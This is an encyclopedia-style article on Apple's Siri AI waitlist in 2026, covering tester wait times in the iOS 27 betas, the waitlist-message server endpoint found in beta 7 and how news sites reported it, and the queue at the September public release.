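# The Siri AI waitlist code in iOS 27 beta 7 and its use at public release

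## Siri AI, Apple's beta releases and the 2024 waitlist

The Siri AI waitlist is the queue that Apple set up in 2026 for access to Siri AI, its rebuilt voice assistant. Users joined it in the Settings app and waited until Apple turned the assistant on for their device. In August 2026, a member of the forum at MacRumors, a news site about Apple products, found that the seventh test versions of iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS Golden Gate (Apple's name for macOS 27) could fetch a waitlist message from Apple's servers. The public release was only weeks away, and journalists took the message as a hint about how Apple would handle the release. Apple had run a similar queue in 2024. Many people without Siri AI in 2026 were not on the waitlist, because Apple did not offer the assistant for their device, language or country.

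### What Apple announced

Apple introduced Siri AI on 8 June 2026 at its annual Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), where it previews the coming year's software. According to Apple (2026), the assistant can hold a conversation, look up current information on the web, answer questions about whatever is on the screen, and search the user's messages, emails and photos. A user might ask for the restaurant a friend recommended in a text, or for the confirmation number in an old hotel email. Siri AI can also act inside apps, for example by drafting an email or editing and sharing a set of photos. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them between devices, and a new iPhone camera mode answers questions about whatever the camera is pointed at.

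Part of Siri AI was overdue, as Apple first showed a Siri with knowledge of the user's personal context in June 2024 but delayed it in March 2025. A class action then alleged false advertising. Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle it, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label*, published the month before the announcement.

Siri AI is one part of Apple Intelligence, the name Apple has used since 2024 for its AI features. The two are easy to confuse in news reports, but Apple Intelligence can be available in a language or country where Siri AI is not.

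### What runs on the device and what runs on servers

The assistant uses a family of five AI models, two of which run on the user's phone, tablet or computer. The smaller of these two, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The larger, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion, which is a lot to hold in a phone's working memory. According to Apple's technical account of the models, the device therefore keeps the whole model in flash storage and loads only the portion that a request needs, between 1 and 4 billion parameters at a time. Many models of this type select a new portion for every word or fragment of a word, but flash storage is too slow for that. Apple's model selects a portion when it first processes the request and changes it only occasionally. AFM 3 Core Advanced gives Siri more expressive voices and makes dictation more accurate.

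The remaining three models run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests that the device cannot handle. AFM 3 Cloud handles most of the server work, and a companion model creates and edits images. AFM 3 Cloud Pro takes the most demanding jobs, such as complex reasoning or tasks that require other software tools. Apple promises that these servers do not store personal data or expose it to anyone, including Apple, and that outside experts can check this. The index that Siri AI searches to find a message or a photo stays on the device.

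Google helped to make the models. In a joint statement with Apple on 12 January 2026, Google (2026) announced a multi-year collaboration under which the next Apple models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". The June wording was a little looser. MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026) reported that the two companies had developed the models together, using the technologies behind the Gemini family. Using these models is different from sending a user's question to Google's Gemini chatbot, because Apple says they run only on the device and on Private Cloud Compute. AFM 3 Cloud Pro does run on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres, but Apple says it extended Private Cloud Compute to those machines with the same privacy guarantees.

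Apple's *WWDC26* (2026), the company's overview of that day's announcements, says that some Apple Intelligence features, including image generation, have daily limits "because they rely on powerful server models". Most paid iCloud+ plans raise the limits. Unlike a waitlist, these limits apply only after someone has access, but a shortage of server capacity could be a reason for either.

### How Apple tests its software, and why people read the code

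Each year, Apple releases the first developer beta, a numbered test version for registered developers, straight after its June keynote. A public beta, open to anyone who enrols, typically follows in July, and the finished system arrives in September. MacRumors expected iOS 27 to follow the same schedule. The first developer beta came out on 8 June and the finished systems on 14 September, both as expected. Apple replaced each beta with a newer one between those dates, and had reached the seventh developer beta by August.

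Apple also used "beta" for Siri AI itself. It planned from the start to release the assistant to the public "as a beta", a label that marks the feature as unfinished. Someone who installed the final iOS 27 in September therefore had a finished operating system with a beta assistant.

A beta gives outsiders a nearly complete operating system, and they can search its files for text, settings and server addresses that Apple has not mentioned. This gives app developers early warning of changes and provides news sites with stories. Similar material sometimes turns up outside the betas. In April 2026 Nicolás Alvarez found server-side code, and MacRumors' *4 New Apple Intelligence Features Found in Apple Code* (2026) concluded that iOS 27 would probably bring at least four new AI features. It predicted that Apple would rely more heavily on Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about images,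 and Apple announced a much expanded version two months later. These finds can be good evidence of what Apple is working on.

They are weaker evidence of what Apple will do. Engineers write code for situations that may never arise, and they build things they later drop. If a feature depends on a server, the code on the phone shows only that the phone can request something. Apple can decide much later what the server sends back, if anything, and can change its mind without releasing new software.

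Features can appear in an Apple beta and then disappear, as Apple Intelligence did in China. A leaker known as L0vetodream reported that it appeared during installation of the first developer beta of iOS 26.5, part of the previous year's system. AppleInsider, another Apple news site, wrote that the features appeared to lack regulatory approval and had since disappeared. Unused code is even less reliable evidence of what Apple will release. Apple's public plans can change too. Its June overview includes the warning "Features are subject to change", and the Siri that it previewed in 2024 did not arrive on time.

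### Who can use Siri AI at all

A person without Siri AI in the autumn of 2026 might have been in the queue and only needed to wait. If the person was ineligible, they would have needed a newer device, a different language setting or a decision by Apple to extend the service.

Language was the easiest of these limits to get round. At first Siri AI worked only on devices set to English, although Apple Intelligence already supported more than a dozen other languages. At its September iPhone event, Apple promised five more for October, listed in the title of Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. On 26 October, Apple released iOS 27.2 and announced that additional languages were available. MacRumors reported that the update also let Siri AI recall earlier conversations. German and Italian, which Apple Intelligence supports, were not among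 the five promised languages.

Apple withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the European Union, and blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that places special duties on the largest technology platforms. One duty is interoperability, which means competitors must be able to use any iPhone hardware or software feature that Apple's own services can use. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that, on the regulators' reading, launching Siri AI would oblige the company to give any rival assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps, without adequate protection against misuse. Apple says it offered a safer alternative, in which rival assistants would reach the same capabilities through an intermediary called Trusted System Agent. It wanted to launch Siri AI while phasing in the intermediary over 18 months, but the European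 Commission, which enforces the DMA, refused.

The Commission rejects this account. According to MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that Apple had asked for an exemption instead of looking for a solution that complied. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* gives the length of the requested exemption as "18+ months". The two sides seem to be describing the same proposal. Apple's phase-in would have put Siri AI on European iPhones well before competitors had equal access to the system, and the Commission regards that interval as a period of noncompliance with the law. It also fears that a head start of that length would entrench Apple in a young market. The actual disagreement is over whether equal access could be made safe from the first day, and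 neither side's public statements settle it.

Apple offers Siri AI in the EU on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. The Commission's list of Apple services subject to the DMA includes iOS and iPadOS but not macOS or visionOS. iPhones in the EU still have the old Siri, so Siri AI is also unavailable on the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone that has it.

Relations had improved slightly by 1 July, when Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* quoted a Commission spokesperson about a call between Tim Cook and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen. But no launch followed, and in October the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman said a delay of about five months was the best case, according to MacRumors' *EU iPhone and iPad Users Could Still Face Months-Long Wait* (2026). That would delay the launch until February 2027, counting from the September release.

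Apple held back Siri AI and its other new AI features in China while it dealt with regulatory requirements. In November 2026, the first developer beta of iOS 27.3 brought some Apple Intelligence features to the country after a two-year wait, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence arrives in China via iOS 27.3 developer beta* (2026). Hüber writes in *Qwen-Chatbot* that these were older functions, such as notification summaries and rewriting tools, and that the full release was planned for December. The planned release includes Qwen, an AI model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but not Siri AI, as Levytam (2026) also notes in *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*.

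Hardware is the remaining limit. Apple's June list had two tiers because only some of the devices that support Siri AI can run the larger on-device model.

| Device | Supports Siri AI | Also runs the larger on-device model |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, and all iPhone 16 models or later | iPhone Air, 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max |
| iPad | iPad mini (A17 Pro), and models with an M1 chip or later | M4 or later with at least 12GB of memory |
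| Mac | MacBook Neo (A18 Pro), and models with an M1 chip or later | M3 or later with at least 12GB of memory |
| Apple Vision Pro | Yes | M5 model |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, SE 3, with a paired iPhone nearby | No |

The standard iPhone 15 is missing from the table, so its owners could install iOS 27 but had no reason to join the waitlist. Apple has since brought Siri AI to home devices. In October it announced a new Apple TV 4K and a new HomePod mini that support it, and on 13 November an update added it to the second- and third-generation Apple TV 4K, MacRumors reported.

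### The waitlist of 2024

When the first iOS 27 beta came out with a waitlist for Siri AI, MacRumors' *How to Get iOS 27's New Siri AI* noted that Apple had used a similar one for Apple Intelligence in iOS 18. That waitlist began in the iOS 18.1 betas in summer 2024, rather than in the first iOS 18 beta, because Apple Intelligence was not part of the initial iOS 18 release. Apple released iOS 18 that September, and Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the United States a month later with iOS 18.1.

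Testers joined the 2024 waitlist from the Apple Intelligence and Siri section of Settings and received a notification when the features were ready. Most people waited minutes or hours. When Apple released iOS 18.1 to everyone in October 2024, ordinary users also had to join the waitlist from the same screen.

A beta waitlist may be only a testing measure that Apple removes once the software is finished, but in 2024 Apple kept one for the public release. That precedent gave some reason to expect a waitlist for Siri AI in September, even without the beta 7 code found in August 2026. It also suggested that the wait would be short, and MacRumors guessed in June that some of the first developers might get in within hours. But one earlier case is weak evidence for either expectation, and a conversational assistant that people might use all day was a bigger feature to launch than the writing tools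 and notification summaries of iOS 18.1.

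## The waitlist in the test versions, June to August 2026

Talk of a waitlist began before Apple announced Siri AI. On 5 June 2026, three days before the keynote, the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman wrote that Apple called the new Siri a "beta" and a "preview" internally. He added that there was "the possibility of a waitlist of some sort" for people who wanted to try new features, as in 2024. *You might have to join a waitlist to try new Siri features* (Miller, 2026) quotes this passage from his preview of the event.

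MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026) took Gurman's cautious forecast to mean September, when the finished system would arrive, and treated the waitlist as a result of the beta label. Gurman's passage mentions both the label and the waitlist but doesn't say that one led to the other. September was a fair reading, since the passage discusses the assistant's release "later this year", but it doesn't give the length of the queue or name the features behind it.

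iDrop News' *You May Need to Wait in Line for iOS 27's New Siri* added a guess that developers would have to queue too, in whichever test version first contained the assistant. The article also mentions a second waitlist from 2024, for the image features of iOS 18.2, where many users waited days or weeks for Image Playground, Apple's image generator. Anyone who expected a short wait in 2026 was relying on the quicker precedent, the iOS 18.1 queue.

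### Joining the queue in beta 1

On 8 June Apple described the new features as "available for developer testing starting today". According to MacRumors, they were in the betas for iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro, and would come to the Apple Watch in a later beta. Developers who installed the iPhone beta that evening still had the old Siri and had to request access to the new one.

To join the waitlist, a tester opened the Siri section of the Settings app, which Apple had renamed from "Apple Intelligence & Siri". A "Try New Siri" button at the top started the sign-up, according to iDrop News' *When Will iOS 27's New Siri AI Features Arrive?* (2026). Christoffel's *iOS 27 beta has a waitlist for accessing new Siri AI* gives much the same steps but mentions a button marked "Join Waitlist", perhaps on the next screen. After that, the settings page showed only that the tester had joined. Lovejoy's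 *Prepare to wait for Siri AI access when iOS 27 launches* gives the wording as "Joined Waitlist".

The old Siri kept working while testers waited. Testers could tell the two apart because the old Siri lights up the edges of the screen, while Siri AI appears in the Dynamic Island, the black area around the front camera. According to the beta, testers would get a notification when "New Siri" was ready.

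iPhone in Canada's *Downloaded the iOS 27 Beta?* (2026) explains that a device downloaded the on-device models only after Apple had approved the waitlist request. In August the MacRumors forum member pdfu, who found the beta 7 code, put the model data at more than 10GB per device. iPhone in Canada also says that Apple approved requests "manually", but it gives no source, and nothing in the testers' accounts suggests that Apple staff reviewed requests individually.

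Some testers got past the waitlist but still did not have a working version of the new Siri. In *Accessing Siri AI on iOS 27 beta 1*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer said the "joined" status had disappeared and they could go through the set-up for the new Siri. But the Siri app never appeared, and the phone went back to an older version of the assistant. The only explanation on the screen was "Siri Update in Progress". An iPhone 17 Pro owner in another thread, *I need Siri ai*, had also got past the waitlist. The settings page read "Siri (Beta)" and parts of the new assistant were there, but Siri still worked like the old version. A tester who still had the old Siri could therefore have been on the waitlist or already past it.

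The settings page showed no position in the queue and no estimate of the wait. In *Siri AI*, a developer who had waited a week complained that this was what made everyone anxious. The delay also affected developers who had to get their own apps ready for the autumn. This developer said it was disrupting their work, and another worried about being a week behind. Apple's support lines could not help at least one person in *Siri Waitlisted Come On*. Developer Support referred the caller to AppleCare, the company's general support service, which suggested calling Developer Support.

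Apple therefore had the queue and the promised notification in place from the first day of testing, more than two months before beta 7 arrived in August. Beta 7 added a message about the wait, and Apple could set that message from its servers.

### How long testers waited

Reported waits range from less than an hour to about two weeks. *Don't expect instant access to Siri AI when stable iOS 27 drops* (PhoneArena, 2026) reports that its writer installed the first beta right after the keynote and got access within the hour, while some others waited a couple of weeks. *How To Get Siri AI In The iOS 27 Public Beta* (Adorno, 2026) reports a wait of up to 72 hours after installing the first beta a week late.

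Two other news sites summarized what testers had told them or posted online. MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches* (2026) says the wait took "up to a week for some people". Lovejoy, writing for 9to5Mac at about the same time, says many testers reported one to two weeks. Neither article states how many reports it draws on. The figures also conflict, because Lovejoy's range extends past MacRumors' maximum of one week.

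Posts on Apple's developer forum support the higher figure. The thread *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist* began in the first days, and its opening post mentions a wave of approvals about four hours after the keynote. Later posters were still waiting after 26, 40 and 41 hours, and some remembered getting off the 2024 waitlist within a couple of hours. One tester got access after roughly 48 hours, and another, in the thread *I've been waiting for Siri AI for 48 hours*, after about 72.

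Further down *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist*, testers report having waited 9, 11 and 12 days without being admitted. The next tester in the thread to be approved got in after installing the second developer beta, but does not say when they had joined the waitlist. Apple released that beta on 22 June, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seeds iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 Second Betas to Developers* (2026), two weeks after the first. An undated post in *I need Siri ai* is from someone who had been waiting since the first beta came out, which could be longer than any of these waits.

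Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because everyone who supplied one chose to do so. People who are still waiting have far more reason to open a thread called "Siri Waitlisted Come On" than people who got in quickly, which pushes the forum figures up. Figures from journalists who cover Apple are skewed the other way, since many of them install the first beta within minutes of its release.

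Many people also posted their figures while they were still waiting. A post that gives 12 days "and counting" sets only a minimum for that person's wait, and the thread does not record when it ended. Some people counted from the keynote and others from the moment they joined, and anyone whose new Siri failed to start after admission might have included those days too. Only Apple knows how many people joined and when it let each of them in. The reports do show that, during the same fortnight and for the same software, some testers got in almost at once while others waited well over a week.

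### Theories about the order of admission

Apple gave no explanation, so testers compared notes, and many assumed that it was admitting people in the order they had joined. The accepted answer in *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist*, by a user called MiniKazok, rests on that assumption. MiniKazok had joined about 90 minutes after the keynote, got in about 48 hours later, and expected the rest of the first day's arrivals to follow. Adorno told readers in July that the sooner they joined, the sooner they would get Siri AI. A developer in *Siri Waitlisted Come On* believed that minutes mattered, because people who downloaded the beta in the first ten minutes had got in and those who took thirty were still waiting.

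Adorno's own case fits this theory poorly. Adorno installed the beta a week late and waited at most 72 hours, so would have had Siri AI by about 18 June. Nobody could have joined the waitlist before 8 June, so the posts reporting waits of 11 and 12 days date from 19 June at the earliest, and their writers had probably joined well before Adorno. The developer in *Siri AI* had also heard from users who joined later and got in sooner.

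Some of the other counterexamples are weaker than they look. One tester, annoyed after waiting 48 hours, had a friend who got in within an hour of joining. An orderly queue would produce the same result if the friend joined first. Still, the evidence is hard to reconcile with a single queue for everyone. Apple could have run separate queues for different devices or countries, each in strict order, and testers would have seen the same inconsistent waits.

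Another suggestion was that Apple let people in by waves. This fits the early reports quite well, with a burst of approvals on the first evening, a long gap, and more approvals about two days later. It would also explain why some latecomers were approved quickly, if they happened to join just before a wave. But some people from the first days were still waiting on day 12, so the waves had not each emptied the queue. Apple must have been choosing among the people waiting, whether at random or by some rule, and waves alone do not explain how it chose. One tester concluded after 41 hours that the process "must be random", though a slow queue would seem the same to someone waiting in it.

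The developer in *Siri AI* thought the rule involved hardware. Newer devices that finished indexing quickly seemed to get through, while an iPhone 15 Pro or an iPad with an M1 chip had to wait even after indexing was complete. But at least two owners of the iPhone 17 Pro Max, the top model at the time, reported in *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist* that they were also stuck. An iPhone 16 Pro Max owner elsewhere was still waiting after more than 50 hours. These cases show that new phones did not always get immediate access, but they don't show whether newer devices had priority, because nobody had counted how many old and new devices were in the queue.

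Indexing attracted the most attention, partly because testers could see it happening. The device itself catalogues the user's files and data to make them visible to Siri, as pdfu explained to a MacRumors reader who had confused indexing with the waitlist. Indexing began when people installed the beta and could run for days, so many testers saw two unfinished processes on the same phone and suspected that one was delaying the other.

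Individual cases contradict the strict version of this theory, since finishing indexing was neither necessary nor sufficient for admission. Testers in two separate threads got the new Siri while their devices were still indexing. A developer in *Siri Waitlisted Come On* had finished indexing but was still in the queue, and another tester, who had never noticed any indexing, was still waiting after 52 hours. A looser link is harder to exclude. The tester who got in after installing beta 2 said the update had also fixed an indexing problem, but the two may be unrelated, particularly since the queue was two weeks old and already moving.

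The same caution applies to the workarounds testers tried. The tester who got in after about 72 hours had restarted the phone in airplane mode and switched its region to Canada and back, among other things, and listed the steps in case they helped others. The next person to reply wrote, "I strongly suspect none of the things you did had any effect." That seems right, because with enough people trying things every few hours, some of them were bound to get in shortly afterwards.

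Jones (2026) reported in *Hack to skip the Siri AI waitlist no longer works* on 23 June that a local method some Mac testers had used to skip the queue had stopped working.

### The public beta in July

Apple released the first public beta of iOS 27 on 13 July and kept the waitlist. The day before, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Public Beta Reportedly Available This Week* (2026) had told readers to expect it, and Thurrott's *Apple Releases First Public Beta for iOS 27, macOS 27, and More* confirmed the release the day after. Adorno told public testers to join the waitlist as before, by opening Settings and choosing the new Siri section. Until Apple admitted them, they had the old Siri with its glowing borders.

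Good figures for this second group are scarce. Adorno's and PhoneArena's wait times come from the developer beta, while Lovejoy and MacRumors write about beta users in general without separating July from June. Public testers who joined in July might have faced a longer line, because enrolment was now open to anyone, or a shorter one, because Apple had already worked through the first rush of developers, but the published reports do not show which.

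The July queue made Gurman's forecast look stronger. If Apple had needed the waitlist only for the first few days of developer testing, it could have dropped it before inviting the public. It kept the waitlist for a wider group five weeks later, so a third use in September seemed plausible. But this was still testing, and Apple had not said what it would do at the release.

On 26 August, eWeek's *Apple's AI-Powered Siri Could Launch With a Waitlist in iOS 27* (2026) repeated the reports of one-to-two-week waits but warned readers not to treat them as a prediction for the public release. It noted that the testers were mostly developers and enthusiasts, while the finished system would reach millions of iPhones at roughly the same time. More people would tend to mean longer waits, but the beta waits depended on how quickly Apple chose to admit people as well as how many had joined, and Apple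 could change that pace in September.

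## The waitlist code found in beta 7

Apple released the seventh developer betas of iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS Golden Gate on 24 August 2026, three weeks before their public release. The iPhone and iPad versions share the build number 24A5424a (iClarified, *Apple Releases iOS 27 Beta 7 and iPadOS 27 Beta 7*, 2026), and the Mac build is 26A5421a (iClarified, *Apple Releases macOS 27 Beta 7 and Revised Release Candidates*, 2026). iClarified notes that by this stage Apple has usually moved on from new features to bug fixes, speed and stability.

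The same day, a MacRumors forum member described new code in beta 7 that Apple had not announced. It included an item called `linwoodWaitTimeMessage` and an endpoint, a server address that a device contacts for a particular piece of information, in this case the message for a user on the Siri AI waitlist. The forum post also includes what Apple's server was sending at the time and the fallback message built into macOS for when the server does not reply.

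The poster thought Apple could use the feature to tell people how long they might wait before downloading the on-device models and turning on Siri AI. News sites reported that possibility within hours. But the message the server was sending in August gave no waiting time.

### The server address

The path of an endpoint works much like the path to a file on a computer, where each part narrows down the one before it. The forum post gives this one:

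`/v1/devices/<UDID>/features/ai.enhanced-siri/waitlist/message`

Apple has not published a description of the address, but its parts follow common conventions and most of them are ordinary words.

| Part of the path | Plain meaning |
|---|---|
| `v1` | Version 1 of this service. Apple can add a version 2 later without cutting off devices that still use the first. |
| `devices` | The request is about a device. |
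| `<UDID>` | A placeholder for the unique device identifier, a code that distinguishes one phone, tablet or computer from all others. |
| `features` | The request is about a feature on that device. |
| `ai.enhanced-siri` | The feature is Siri AI, under an internal name. |
| `waitlist` | The request is about the queue for that feature. |
| `message` | The device wants the text to show the user. |

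Because the path includes the device identifier, Apple's server can send a different message to each device. Someone with an iPhone and a Mac on the waitlist could see two different messages. The post describes the message as specific to both the user and the device, but nothing in the path identifies a user. A device might send account details with its request, but those would not appear in the path.

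The last part of the path is `message`, which suggests that the server sends text rather than a number the phone could count down or turn into a date. Apple can include a number of days in that text or give no estimate. The name `linwoodWaitTimeMessage` is better evidence that Apple had waiting times in mind. An engineer who wanted only to promise a notification would have had little reason to write "wait time", although programmers sometimes choose imprecise names.

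Apple was already using the name "enhanced Siri" internally before beta 7. In the Apple developer forum thread *iOS 27 beta 3/4*, a tester whose phone never got Siri AI posted logs containing the label `com.apple.Siri.EnhancedSiriDisablement`. The phone had run the same check hundreds of times and found no enrolment under way.

### The name "Linwood"

"Linwood" was a reported code name for the new Siri a year before beta 7. In August 2025, 9to5Mac (2025) quoted a Bloomberg report that Apple was developing two versions of the assistant. Linwood ran on Apple's own models and Glenwood ran on outside technology, and Apple was testing them against each other before choosing one. Google had already started training a model that could run on Apple's servers.

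The name therefore supports the poster's view that the new item belongs to Siri AI. It is not reliable evidence of which models the assistant uses, because under the 2025 definition Linwood would be the version without Google, but Siri AI ended up using Google's technology.

By 2026 reporters were using another code name, Campos. Daring Fireball's *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri* (2026) quotes Mark Gurman's January report that Apple planned a chatbot by that name for the version 27 systems. A smaller Siri update, without the chatbot, was due first in iOS 26.4. In August, 9to5Mac found the string `com.apple.campo` beside a new Siri entry in Apple's developer tools for tvOS 27, the Apple TV system.

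Apple's software that summer contained at least three internal names that seem to refer to the same assistant. Most likely, engineers began this part while Linwood was the current name and never changed it. Users don't see the name, and changing it could break code that refers to it. Linwood may also have survived as the name of one component, such as the search through personal data that Apple first promised in 2024, but the forum post doesn't show whether it did.

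### How the message reaches the user

After the user joins the waitlist in Settings, the device sends its identifier to the endpoint and displays the message the server returns. If no reply comes, perhaps because the server is down or the device is offline, the user sees the fallback message.

Users who lose the connection should keep their place in the queue, since this endpoint supplies only text. Apple admits devices in a separate step, after which the user gets the notification Apple had promised testers since June and the device can download the on-device models.

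It is unclear how often a device repeats its request. It might do so whenever the user opens the Siri page in Settings, or only every few hours. The interval would matter if Apple changed its estimates often, because a new message has no effect until the device fetches it.

The fallback message and the server's message differ in only two places, so a Mac owner in August would hardly have noticed which one was on the screen. The fallback begins "You'll be notified when the new version of Siri is available" and ends "for your Mac". The server's message uses "You will" instead of "You'll" and "device" instead of "Mac". Both promise a notification without giving a date, a number of days or a place in the queue.

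Anyone who saw the word "device" on a Mac was reading text from the server, so the new connection worked. The word also suggests that Apple had written one general message for all its products, slightly less personal than the one already on the Mac. The message may be a harmless placeholder, which engineers often use while they test a connection. Apple could equally have meant it as the finished message, and one reply from one day of testing is not enough to rule that out.

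The poster makes a claim about beta 7 "across OS releases", but most of the detail concerns macOS. The poster explains how macOS fetches the message and quotes only the Mac's fallback. MacRumors listed the affected systems as iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS Golden Gate. That is probably right, since Apple's systems share a lot of code and a message meant only for Macs wouldn't need the word "device". But the post includes no text from an iPhone, where far more people would join the waitlist than on a Mac.

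### Why a server-set message is useful

The fallback message could never give a good estimate, because Apple writes it before anyone has joined the queue and every Mac with that version of the system has the same text. A message from the server avoids both problems, as the example below shows. Its numbers are made up, because Apple has not published any.

Suppose a user joins the waitlist with 6 million devices ahead, and Apple admits devices in the order they joined. The wait in days is the number of devices ahead divided by the number Apple admits each day:

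- At 1 million a day, the wait is 6 ÷ 1 = 6 days.
- At 2 million a day, the wait is 6 ÷ 2 = 3 days.

If the six-day estimate were part of iOS, Apple could correct it only by releasing an update that the user would then have to install. Beta 7 came about a week after beta 6, so even at that pace the user could be off the waitlist before the correction arrived. If a server supplies the message instead, Apple can change the text there, and the device shows the new version the next time it contacts the server.

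Apple might also change the rate while the user is waiting. After two days at 1 million devices a day, 4 million would still be ahead of the user. If Apple then doubled the rate, those 4 million would clear in two more days, for a total wait of four days. The wait shown in the message could start at six days, drop to four after two days of waiting, and fall to two as soon as the rate doubled.

Another user, who joins with 10 million devices ahead, needs a different message from the start, giving a wait of either ten days at the slower rate or five at the faster one. A single estimate would be wrong for most of the queue. The device identifier in the path lets the server avoid this by looking up the device's position before it replies.

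These calculations assume an orderly queue, but the waits that testers reported in June were hard to reconcile with one. If Apple instead picked 1 million devices at random each day from a fixed group of 6 million, each device would be equally likely to get in on any of the six days, and the average wait would be 3.5 days. Unless Apple drew the whole order in advance, it could not give anyone a personal date, only a range of one to six days.

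Apple can also use the same system to avoid giving an estimate. In the first days after a release, it would not know how many people would join, and a vague message is safer than a number it might have to retract. The text the server sent in August would suit that purpose well.

### Who found the code

MacRumors credited the find to the forum member Mactracker in a copy of its article stored on 24 August, and to pdfu in a copy stored on 22 October.

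The later copy has no correction note, and no explanation from MacRumors is known. The site may have published the wrong name and then fixed it, or Mactracker and pdfu may be the same member, who changed user names after the article came out. No direct evidence supports either possibility.

The other evidence favours pdfu. In late August, a user of that name answered readers' questions under the article and told one worried tester that people who already had Siri AI would not need to rejoin the waitlist. By 4 September, MacRumors' *macOS 26.7 Code Hints at Two Unreleased Apple Game Controllers* (2026), by the same writer as the waitlist article, had credited pdfu with another discovery. That find came from a near-final version of macOS 26.7 that Apple had released in mid-August. If pdfu was already searching Mac software that month, that would help explain why the waitlist post has so much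 about macOS.

MacRumors' *Apple Is Testing a Four-HomePod Surround System, Code Suggests* (2026), published the same day, also credits pdfu. MacRumors later called the forum member "an intriguing source of code discoveries in recent weeks". The HomePod find proved accurate. The code referred to front-left, front-right, rear-left and rear-right speakers, and on 13 October Apple announced an Apple TV 4K that supports four HomePods in front and rear pairs, as MacRumors reported.

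This is a good sign for pdfu's reading of Apple's code, though a speaker arrangement differs from a queue that Apple controls from its servers. The waitlist find also depends less on the finder's reputation than an anonymous leak would, because the post names the exact item and address, which anyone with beta 7 and suitable tools could check.

### From the forum post to the headlines

On 24 August, MacRumors ran the headline "Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches", but the article said only that "it appears" Apple would use a waitlist and limit access at first. In describing the message, MacRumors also went further than the forum post, which said Apple could use the feature to give people an idea of their wait. MacRumors wrote, "It looks like Apple will give a clear estimate of the wait".

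Lovejoy, writing for 9to5Mac, quoted the post's opening sentence, which describes "personalized wait time messages". Readers could easily take that phrase to mean that the messages contain times. Lovejoy called the code "intended to provide an estimate" and then said the estimate comes from the server, as if the server were already sending one.

By 26 August, eWeek, which cited MacRumors instead of the forum post, had added that the estimates were "personalized" and "server-generated". But eWeek was the most careful of the three about the public release. It said Apple had not confirmed that the waitlist would remain, and it used "could" in its headline.

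None of these three articles quotes the message the server was sending. This was a serious omission, because the forum post included the message, which showed that there was no estimate yet. The articles also amount to a single piece of evidence about the code, because MacRumors and Lovejoy both worked from the forum post, eWeek worked from MacRumors, and none of them reports checking the beta independently.

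Other sites focused on the waitlist. The headline of AppleInsider's *You'll have to wait in line for Siri AI in iOS 27* (2026) presents the wait as certain, but the summary warns only that users "may not" have access at first. PhoneArena stated as fact that Apple would require people who installed the public release to join a waitlist, as it had in the betas, and didn't mention the new code.

The reports tended not to distinguish between the queue testers had been using since June, the message Apple had just added and the plans journalists expected for September. MacRumors, for example, reported that beta 7 included "waitlist infrastructure", which could suggest that the queue was new, although the article later mentions the waitlist in earlier betas.

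| Claim | Status on 24 August | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users join a queue in Settings | Already existed | In use since the first beta in June |
| Apple notifies users when Siri AI is ready | Already existed | Promised in the first beta |
| A device can fetch its waitlist message from a server | New in beta 7 | The item and endpoint in the forum post |
| Apple can change the message without a software update | New in beta 7 | Follows from the use of a server |
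| The message will give a waiting time | Inferred | The name of the item, but not the text the server sent |
| The public release will have a waitlist | Inferred | The new code, the beta queue and the 2024 precedent |

The fallback message is hard to place in this table because the forum post doesn't say whether Apple added it in beta 7. The June betas already included a promise of a notification, so the text may be older than the endpoint.

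Of the two inferences, the one about the public release had much better support. Apple added the message late in the test period, when it would normally be finishing existing features. If pdfu was right that testers with Siri AI would not have to rejoin, most of them would never see the new message. It would be useful mainly to people who had yet to join, and by far the largest group of them would arrive in September. Apple could instead have built it for the remaining beta testers, or as a precaution it might never use, but that would have been a lot of work for a queue with three weeks left to run. AppleInsider's *How to join the Siri AI waitlist in iOS 27* (2026) confirmed on 14 September that Apple had kept the waitlist for the public release.

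Apple could run a queue in September with the message it was already sending. Giving each user a clear estimate of the waiting time was a much bigger step, because Apple would have to count the devices ahead of that user and commit to a rate of admission.

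## The waitlist at the public release, September and October 2026

Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, and users had to join a waitlist before they could use Siri AI. Apple announced that day that the assistant "is here", while AppleInsider told readers how to join the waitlist. A day later, MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026) told people who had installed the update and were wondering where the new Siri and its separate app were that they had to join the waitlist to get either.

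The iPad and Mac systems came out on the same day, 14 September. Apple had announced the date at its iPhone event the week before, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). Mendes's *macOS 27 Golden Gate now available, here is everything new* (2026) reported on the day that the Mac system was rolling out to everyone. Two days later, MacRumors' *Apple Seeds First macOS Golden Gate 27.2 Beta to Developers* (2026) gave the same launch date.

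### The queue on iPads and Macs

There is less evidence of a queue on iPads and Macs, because the September guides were mostly for iPhone owners. The most direct statement is in iTouch.hu's *Siri AI várólista mostantól csak nagy kereslet esetén* (2026), a Hungarian article published in November. It says that turning on Siri AI had until then automatically put the user on the waitlist. It lists the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro as devices with the Siri AI beta but doesn't say that each had a queue.

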